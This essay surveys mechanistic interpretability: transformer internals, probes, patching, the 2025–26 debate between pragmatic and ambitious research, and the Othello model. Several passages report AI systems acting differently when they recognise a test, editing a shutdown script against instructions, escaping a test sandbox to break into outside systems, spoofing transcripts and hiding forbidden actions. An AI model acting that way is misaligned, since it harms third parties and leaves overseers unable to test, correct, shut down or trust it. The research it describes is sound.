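# What interpretability research can find out about the inside of neural networks

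## What can be observed inside a neural network

Interpretability research studies what trained neural networks represent, how they compute, and how this structure forms in training. A neural network is a program built from simple arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions, whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The people who build a network know the training procedure and the arithmetic, but not what method the finished network uses to translate a sentence or recognise a face.

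Researchers have looked inside neural networks since at least 1991, when Jeffrey Elman tracked the internal state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges and the deeper ones more complex patterns. Soon afterwards, other researchers found single units in text models that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Most current work concerns the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of this research that changes a network's internals to learn what causes what.

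### From a prompt to a next-word score

Weights, also called parameters, are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. A large language model has billions of them, sometimes trillions. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training starts from random values, presents a snippet of text, and nudges the weights to make the correct next word slightly more likely, repeating this trillions of times. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from its weights and the current input, so they change with every prompt.

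Before a model processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word becomes one token, this prompt has eleven. The model looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of what researchers call the residual stream at that token's position.

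Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture that most later work uses. The residual stream is a channel that does no processing of its own; every layer "reads" from it and "writes" to it, where reading means multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights and writing means adding a result back in. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream on entering layer $\ell$, and one leaves out some rescaling, then

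$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention heads have added their part. Since layers only add, the final vector equals the embedding plus everything that every head and MLP wrote along the way. This is a great convenience for research, because it lets a researcher split a result into contributions from separate parts. It also means that information persists in the stream until some later layer writes its negative.

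Attention heads move information from one position to another. Consider one head at work on the last token, "is". It computes a query vector from the stream at "is" and a key vector from the stream at every position up to and including that one. The dot product of the query with each key, suitably scaled, gives a score per position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A$ that sum to one. The head then takes a value vector from each position, averages these with the weights, and adds the result to the stream at "is":

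$$\Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, W_V\, h_{t'}.$$

The matrices for queries and keys determine where the head takes information from, and those for values and outputs ($W_V$ and $W_O$) determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two jobs are separable, so researchers can study them separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the same split. In the spider prompt, the model's prediction comes from the stream at "is", and the embedding of "is" contains nothing about legs or webs. Whatever the network works out at the earlier words can reach this last position only through attention heads.

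An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (the classic one replaces negative numbers with zero). It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to get an update of the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. Barez and colleagues write that heads mostly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. An MLP would therefore be a natural place to look for the step from "spins webs" to "spider", though only an experiment could confirm that the step happens there.

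After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream vector at "is" into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In a competent model, "eight" or "8" is among the most probable tokens. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next one.

### Exact numbers without labels

Anyone who holds the weights can print every number in this process exactly. For an imagined model with 34 layers and a residual stream of 2,500 entries, the stream alone yields 935,000 numbers for the eleven tokens of the spider prompt, not counting heads and neurons. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that experiments on networks are perfectly reproducible and that researchers can intervene at any point of the computation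 with any precision. They call interpretability a "strange science" because it studies a mathematical function that researchers know completely at the lowest level but still have to investigate by experiment.

A printout of a network's activations has no entry labeled "spider". Finding where the network represents spiders is hard, partly because individual entries of the residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues show that if one rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the numbers would change but the model would behave exactly as before. Individual MLP neurons are more likely to be meaningful, since the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but many are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things.

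Researchers can record every neuron's response in an artificial network to as many stimuli as they like, with no lab work, according to the note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. Recording from a brain is slow and captures only some of the neurons. The human brain has around 86 billion neurons, each with inputs from some 10,000 others on average, according to *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena in terms of neuron activity*. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication underlying flexible sensorimotor sequences*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used two of the newest electrode probes at once in mice and recorded an average of 1,139 neurons per session. The project behind *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* had to pool recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories to reach 621,733 neurons.

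Full access to the brain might not be enough for neuroscientists to understand it. Biologists have mapped the complete wiring of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, but *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* quotes the view that "that connectome by itself has not explained anything". In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip, which engineers understand at every level and on which any experiment is possible. The methods found structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information. Exhaustive testing may also be impractical. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites results showing that a full account of a network's circuits would, in the worst case, require a number of silencing experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even with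 full access, researchers still have to decide which quantities to examine.

### Features, directions and circuits

Researchers have mostly settled on studying features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents in its activations, such as "this text is in Spanish" or "a bracket is still open". Researchers don't agree on a stricter definition. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) count any interpretable property encoded in neurons as a feature. Barez and colleagues require a structure in the activations that predicts a concept and also has a causal effect on behaviour tied to that concept. A researcher can establish a feature by observation alone under the looser definition, but the stricter one also requires an intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles because researchers posit both to explain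 what they can see.

A feature often corresponds to a direction. An activation vector with 2,500 entries is a point in a 2,500-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The strength of the feature is how far the activation extends along the arrow, which is the dot product $\phi^\top h$ of the direction $\phi$ with the activation $h$. An example with two neurons shows why single neurons can mislead. If the "spider" direction is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the feature is strongly present. The activation (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the feature is absent, even though the first neuron is more active than before. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by its strength. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since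 researchers have also found features with curved or otherwise nonlinear shapes. A related idea, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A run of the model can be drawn as a graph, with heads, MLP layers or features as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges. A circuit is part of that graph. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka reserve the word for the minimal part responsible for a task, whereas Barez and colleagues require only that the components jointly contribute. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a whole capability and test it on a dataset, while others trace what happened on a single prompt. A circuit that accounts for the spider prompt may not account for counting legs in general.

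### What would count as evidence

Researchers can easily test a model's outputs on thousands of inputs to measure how often it gives the right answer and find where it fails. Such tests alone cannot identify the internal process that produced an answer, because two models with identical behaviour may compute it in different ways, and they do not guarantee how a model will behave on untested inputs.

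The spider prompt illustrates what more there is to find out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this prompt, and the tutorial *J-Space* (2026) tries a close variant on a small open model. The evidence below, however, is invented for illustration.

The first question is whether the network represents "spider" anywhere, since the word does not occur in the prompt. To find out, a researcher could write several hundred prompts that hint at various animals without naming them, record the residual stream at the last token of each, and train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the animal. If the probe is right 95% of the time on new prompts with new clues, and a second probe given only the word embeddings does far worse, then "spider" is decodable from the stream. The clues must be new because a probe trained on spider prompts that all mention webs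 could succeed by detecting the word "webs". The correct answer "eight" would not show that the network represents "spider", since the network might link "legs" and "webs" directly to "eight". If the probe fails, the information might still be there in a form that a simple classifier cannot pick up.

Information that a probe can decode from the activations may have no effect on the answer, however accurate the probe is. To learn whether the network uses "spider", the researcher has to intervene. Suppose she replaces the "spider" direction in the stream with the "dog" direction during the run, and the top answer changes from "eight" to "four", while a change of the same size in a random direction leaves it at "eight". This is good evidence that the network uses "spider". If she had instead deleted a large part of the stream and got gibberish, she would have shown only that a large deletion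 disrupts the network. If the answer had stayed at "eight" despite her intervention, the question would remain open, because networks can contain several groups of components that do the same thing. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which other components took over the function of a part that researchers had switched off.

The successful swap doesn't show what steps the network takes. It might even have worked only because the "dog" direction happened to contain a bit of "four". An explanation of how the network computes the answer has to identify the parts involved and what each one does. Perhaps an early head carries "spins" to the position of "webs", an MLP there writes "spider", a later head carries that to "is", and a late MLP combines it with "legs" to raise the score of "eight". Each step leads to a prediction. If the researcher removes the later head's contribution, the network might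 also get worse at answering questions about what spiders eat, but not at answering unrelated questions. If she keeps only the proposed circuit and holds the rest of the network at neutral values, the circuit should still produce "eight", and the right numbers for ants and dogs. A list of components whose removal lowers the score is not enough, because it shows that they matter but not what they do. The model's own written explanation is not enough either, because it is just another output.

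The finished weights alone cannot show how the arrangement arose. Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. These might show that "spider" becomes decodable at step 20,000 and correct answers begin at step 25,000. That order suggests the first change led to the second, but some third change could have caused both. Finding sentences about spiders and webs in the training text would show that the network could have learned the link from them. The decisive test is to train again from the same starting weights without those sentences and see whether the intermediate step fails to form.

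Finally, the finding might hold for only one network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka discuss the universality hypothesis, which says that similar features and circuits recur across models and tasks. If it is true, lessons from small models may carry over to large ones. The fact that two networks both answer "eight" is not evidence for the hypothesis. A researcher would have to repeat the probe, the swap and the circuit tests on networks with different starting weights, sizes and training texts. She would have to compare their parts by what activates them and what they affect, because neurons are numbered arbitrarily and neuron 512 in one network need not correspond to neuron 512 in another. If three networks went through "spider" but a fourth, the smallest, went straight from "webs" and "legs" to "eight", the finding would hold only for the first three, and she would have good reason to examine the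 fourth.

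## The case for treating interpretability as a research practice, and the objections

In the spider example, the probe, the swap of directions and the circuit test each provided information that the other two could not. The case for treating interpretability as a practice starts from this difference between methods. Its defenders compare the field to a natural science, where instruments are replaced over time, and argue that the failure of one method is weak evidence about whether people can understand networks at all. The argument has four premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

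### Four premises

Different interpretability methods answer different questions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model trained to rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It can find features that nobody had thought to look for, whereas anyone training a probe has to choose the property beforehand. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues from that team (2025) call SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, but they advise anyone who already knows what to study to build a dataset for it instead. Judging the whole field by the record of SAEs would confuse the questions SAEs answer well with those they answer badly.

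Each method also fails in its own way, so agreement between methods is evidence. Suppose a method reports a feature in 80% of the cases where the network has it and in 20% of the cases where the network doesn't. Starting from even odds, one positive report makes the odds 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A positive report from a second method with the same error rates makes them 16 to 1, or 94%. Writing $F$ for the presence of the feature and $a$ and $b$ for the two reports,

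$$\frac{P(F\mid a,b)}{P(\neg F\mid a,b)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\neg F)}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid F)}{P(a\mid \neg F)}\cdot\frac{P(b\mid F)}{P(b\mid \neg F)}.$$

The formula holds only if the two methods err independently. If the second method is wrong in exactly the same cases as the first, the probability stays at 80%. For example, two probes trained on the same spider prompts, all mentioning webs, could agree because both detect the word "webs".

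In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, test a method that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text. When the researchers audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. They note that nothing in the method's training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions, so they had reason to check their findings, and they did so with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. Results from varied prompts can also mislead, but not because a model invented a description.

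Investigators sometimes have only one kind of evidence. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the outside investigators, from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internals. METR found that the agents had spoofed small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out having missed better forgeries. A recording of the agents' activations would have had its own weaknesses, but editing a transcript does not change such a recording.

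Findings can also outlast the techniques that produced them. Using SAEs, researchers discovered that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing, and that result did not become false when DeepMind's team moved its effort elsewhere. Other findings have held up less well. A circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons became a standard example of superposition, but Cammarata, one of its two discoverers, now calls that interpretation an error in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, think that most insights into today's models will be of little direct use for future systems, and that such work matters mainly because it shows which methods can be trusted. In their view, the discovery about known and unknown entities was more valuable as evidence for SAEs than as an insight into why models make things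 up.

The remaining premise is that nobody can foresee the uses of basic knowledge. Its defenders can point to the steam engine, which, like language models today, worked before there was a settled theory of it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and in 1824 Sadi Carnot published his theory of how efficient heat engines can be. The thermodynamics that grew out of Carnot's work later proved useful in chemistry. But Carnot started from a practical question, how much work an engine can get out of heat, so the example supports studying a technology closely more than it supports studying it without a purpose.

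### Natural science as the standard

In *Zoom In* (2020), an article about circuits in the image classifier InceptionV1, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues proposed judging interpretability research by the standards of natural science. They called the field pre-paradigmatic, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, because researchers did not yet agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. Some researchers wanted a metric for scoring interpretability methods, as is usual in machine learning, and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues suggested studying a network as biologists study an organism, by testing whether specific claims about it are true. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if she edits its weights, and a wrong prediction is evidence that she has misunderstood it.

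"Zoom In" (Olah et al., 2020) gives seven lines of evidence that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Among other things, the researchers generated images that strongly excited the neurons, looked at which photographs did the same, and tested synthetic curves. They also read the detection algorithm off the weights, then set weights by hand to make neurons that behaved much like the originals. The agreement between these tests supports the claim, because a neuron that only responded to some curved photographs would be unlikely to pass them all. The paper acknowledges that this rigour limits its scope, since a claim about a small circuit covers far less than a claim about how the whole model behaves.

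Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who called interpretability a "strange science", also define what it would mean for an explanation of a network to be true. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's. If $x_i$ is the network's activation at layer $i$ and $s_i$ is the value the explanation predicts for that layer, then $s_i$ should be close to $x_i$ at every layer, for all inputs in some chosen set. Matching the outputs is not enough. One program might add two numbers by carrying digits and another by looking up the answer in a table. An explanation that describes carrying would be false of the second program even if it predicted every sum correctly.

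This gives researchers something to be right or wrong about, but people might not be able to follow the right explanation even once someone had found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and regard mechanistic interpretability as intractable without it. They also allow that a network may sometimes have memorised its answers or rely on many faulty rules of thumb, and a true explanation would then be a long, dull list.

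### Two laboratories change their priorities

On 1 December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that over the previous year it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now starts with a problem it considers important for making artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work) go well. It then picks a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models that stands in for the problem, and tries the simplest methods first, including ones that ignore the model's internals.

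Much of their reasoning concerns time they feel they lost. In their SAE research they had tried to reduce the error with which an SAE reproduces activations, but they could not tell how small the error needed to be or what reducing it would make possible. They learned more from practical tasks, including those where SAEs did worse than they had hoped. Near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, and they thought it plausible that AGI would arrive fairly soon. Meanwhile, models had become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly.

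Their leading example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. A team under Jack Lindsey took a direction that represented awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This technique, called steering, is one of the simplest in the field, and SAEs did not beat it. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue that interpretability research needs objective tasks connected to concrete safety goals.

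A second investigation relied on prompts and the model's written reasoning, without examining its internals. The DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. The model could edit the shutdown script, and it sometimes did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The team read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and found that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. A detailed analysis of the model's circuits might have led to the same conclusion, but with far more work.

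Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of priorities on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It especially wants to detect misalignment that a model does not put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on model cognition and on how models generalise from their training.

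Lindsey writes about new demand for interpretability, whereas DeepMind's team wrote largely about what the old agenda had failed to deliver. Claude models and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the people who investigate such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking". Reading its outputs may become less reliable for this purpose. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The simple method that explained Gemini's behaviour works only while models write down what drives their behaviour.

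The two teams also disagree about when to use objective tasks. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's group starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries features, probes and steering until it works out what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but of little help along the way. DeepMind's team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful at this kind of exploration, but recommends tighter rules for most other researchers.

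Academic researchers have made related demands. In 2026, Hadas Orgad and colleagues called for "actionable interpretability", research whose findings people can act on. Barez (2026) complains in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action", and proposes a system that users such as doctors could question about a model's behaviour. A doctor would get an explanation in medical terms and could order a specific correction without knowing how the network works.

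### The defence of full reverse engineering

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He gives his own opinion, not his team's. He reports good progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the model. Some of that progress came from his team's work on circuit sparsity, which trains networks with most of their weights at zero so that the circuits are easier to trace.

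One of Gao's reasons is that mechanistic understanding helps most where researchers cannot tell two hypotheses apart from the outside. Gemini's written reasoning showed the cause of its behaviour, and a clearer prompt confirmed it. A model that concealed its reasons might disable the same script whether it was confused or hostile, and any experiment on its outputs might give the same result either way. Lindsey's evidence that models do more of their reasoning silently strengthens Gao's point, though Lindsey's team drew a more practical conclusion from it. This is a good argument for looking inside the model, but researchers may not need to understand everything there, since the auditors of Sonnet 4.5 needed only one direction.

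A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted that the goal was attainable, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no human mind can hold all of it. The commenter then considered a weaker goal, that a person with plenty of time could answer any specific question about the system. This would not require anyone to hold the whole model in mind, but the answer to a single question might still be too long to grasp. If the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true, patient work on circuits should eventually add up to an understanding of the whole, but if it is false, the results may become less readable as the work becomes more rigorous.

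Nanda himself once hoped for a full understanding, but Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, wrote that in Nanda's view the most ambitious version of the project was "probably dead". The DeepMind post is milder, and leaves open the possibility that reverse engineering will succeed with more time and investment. It argues about what the next researcher to join the field should do, and does not ask everybody to stop. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, agrees with the pragmatists that progress has to be grounded in behaviour and data, but argues that each side is missing something.

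### Whether the practice can fail

If no failed technique counts against interpretability, it is hard to see what would. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott listed methods that had raised hopes and then disappointed, including SAEs. They doubted that anyone could compress a model of about a terabyte into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. When DeepMind's team announced its pivot, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for doing openly what most people do quietly, and added that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable".

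Defenders can answer that the practice is accountable in the ordinary scientific way, because it consists of many claims and each of them can fail. DeepMind's team predicted that probes built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, found that they mostly did not, and cut back its SAE research as a result. Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise explanations built from small components. They favour studying a network's high-level representations, which also means looking at its activations, so on a broad definition of interpretability they are proposing a different way to do it.

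The broad definition also makes the objection hard to dismiss. Nanda and colleagues say that much of their current work is not mechanistic interpretability, and that they don't care about the label. If reading a chain of thought counts as a success for the field, then almost any successful study of a model will. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, notes that success stories are multiplying quickly while outsiders still react with anything from scepticism to dismissal. A list of successes will not persuade the sceptics unless it comes with the number of attempts and a comparison with simpler methods. A commenter under DeepMind's post recalled Kuhn's view that a paradigm earns its status by being better than its competitors at solving problems that its practitioners recognise as acute. By that standard, the practice would fail if simpler methods kept solving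 those problems first, even if no one refuted it.

### Curiosity and tasks

DeepMind's team worries that research driven by curiosity drifts without checks, and cites its own months of work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as an example. It advises researchers to set a time limit in advance, often about two weeks for a first signal, and then ask whether their findings help with any real task. If the findings don't help but the researchers want to continue, the team advises extending the limit only once.

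Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment under the post. He expects reasoning about impact to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he wrote that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change (an account of how the work will lead to the desired effect) in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He later clarified that his harsher remarks were aimed mainly at other parts of AI safety research.

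Ngo's examples come from people whose curiosity led to important discoveries. Newton also spent years on alchemy without comparable results, and he presumably could not have said in advance which of his interests would matter. Another participant in the discussion replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest, incremental work. DeepMind's team concedes that undirected science may produce the largest discoveries and says that its own members disagree about how much of it to do. But it argues that many researchers prefer such work anyway, so the field probably has more than enough of it. The post includes no figures on how researchers currently divide their time to support that claim.

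*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that judging work by task metrics alone crowds out understanding. The pragmatists recognise part of this danger. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", would score perfectly on a badly chosen benchmark and miss real strategic deception. Today's tasks are also an unreliable guide to which methods will matter, since DeepMind's team admits that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over many steps in complex environments. A promising but immature method could do worse than a simple baseline on every current task and be dropped before researchers had time to improve it.

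In reply, Nanda and colleagues argue that a task can test understanding. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. A researcher who thinks she understands some behaviour can also check a prediction that would be unlikely to come true if she were wrong. Gao and Olah could accept either test. However, these tests require a goal to hide or a hypothesis to check, and the researchers who found that models keep track of which entities they know had not expected to find this.

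## Testing what information a network holds and whether it uses it

Most experiments on a network's internals begin with a guess about what the network represents. As in the spider example, a researcher can check the guess first with a probe and then with an intervention. Researchers have done both many times with a small model trained on the board game Othello, but they still disagree about what the results mean.

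### Probes

A researcher trains a probe on activation vectors from one layer and one token position, each with a label such as the animal that the prompt hints at. The network itself does not change, and she measures the probe's accuracy on inputs that she kept out of the training. The most common choice is a linear probe,

$$P(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)_y,$$

where $h$ is the activation and $y$ a label. Training the probe sets the matrix $W$ and the constants $b$. Each row of $W$ belongs to one label and is a direction in activation space. The probe takes the dot product of the activation with every row, adds the constant, and predicts the label with the highest result.

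Between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked what such results show. If the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has computed.

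Hewitt and Liang gave the probe a second, meaningless task. If the real task is to predict each word's part of speech, the control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a part of speech at random, so "spider" might count as a verb in every sentence. These labels are unrelated to anything the network learned, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 70% on the random ones has a selectivity of 20 percentage points. A probe that scores 91% and 89% has a selectivity of only 2 points, so its slightly better result on the real labels is much weaker evidence about the network.

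Probes with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in selectivity. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the random labels with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular method of restraining a probe by randomly switching off parts of it during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

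Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

This explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks. To apply a random label, a probe has to recognise the word, and some activations make that easier than others. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe reached 74.48% on a random part-of-speech task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by the usual measure, although the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Selectivity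 is safest for comparing probes on the same activations, and a single figure means little without such a comparison.

A control task also has to test for the particular shortcut that a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying in an activation from a model's written chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. In one control, the researchers gave all activations from the same position the same random label, and in another they shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. A probe that beats the second control must be distinguishing successes from failures at a given position. All 50 probes at the layers used in the main analysis beat it, by an average of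 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Even a highly selective probe shows only a correlation between activations and labels, so the researcher still has to intervene to test whether the network uses the information. The most informative interventions usually compare two prompts. For example, the spider prompt from earlier can be the "clean" prompt and "The number of legs on the animal that chases cats is" the "corrupted" one. They have the same length and differ in two words.

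In activation patching, the researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the activations. She runs the corrupted prompt and notes the output. She then runs the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and position she overwrites the activation with the saved one and lets the rest of the computation continue. To measure the effect, she needs a number for how strongly the network prefers the clean answer, such as the score of "eight" minus the score of "four". If $s$ is this difference, the recovery is

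$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose $s$ is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 after the patch. Then $R$ = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the difference. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect. Recovery is below 0 if the patch pushes the output the wrong way and above 1 if it overshoots.

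A high recovery is informative when the patch is narrow, for example when patching a single attention head in the middle of the network restores most of the difference. By contrast, patching the whole residual stream at "is" after the last layer must give $R = 1$, because the network computes its prediction from that vector alone. The recoveries of separate components need not add up to 1, because two heads may carry the same information or may work only together.

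Researchers can also copy a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the clean activation at that place is necessary. If the network still answers "eight", it didn't need that activation. The same activation might still have been enough to restore the answer in the corrupted run, so a component can pass one test and fail the other.

Ablation removes something without replacing it with a value from a particular prompt. The crudest version sets a component's output to zero. Since zero may be an unusual value for that component, many researchers substitute its average over many inputs. It is also possible to remove one direction and leave the rest of the activation intact. For a direction $\phi$ of length 1, the new activation is

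$$h' = h - (\phi^\top h)\,\phi.$$

The dot product of the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (4, 2) is 4. Subtracting 4 times the direction, which is (2.4, 3.2), from the activation leaves (1.6, −1.2). The new activation has no component along the direction, because 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.

Steering adds a direction $v$ to a network's activations $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A researcher can try several positive and negative values of $\alpha$ to see whether the effect grows steadily with strength. A large $\alpha$ may show what a direction can do without showing that it does so in ordinary use. If suppressing the direction makes a behaviour disappear, that is better evidence that the behaviour depended on it.

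### A board inside a model of Othello moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

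Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer only to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, with no information about the rules, the colours or which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without all games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, a quarter of all possible games. The rate of illegal moves was still only 0.02%.

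Next they trained probes to detect whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer did much better, and their error rate fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer. Since more powerful probes can learn more by themselves, the researchers also ran both kinds on an untrained network as a control. On that network, the linear probes got 27% to 29% of squares wrong, and the probes with a hidden layer got about 26% wrong. The hidden layer helped very little on the untrained network, so the probes' extra power does not explain their success on the trained one.

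The control also shows that a decodable property may mean little. The probes identified about three quarters of the squares from the activations of a network that almost always chose illegal moves. Even random weights preserve some information about the players' moves.

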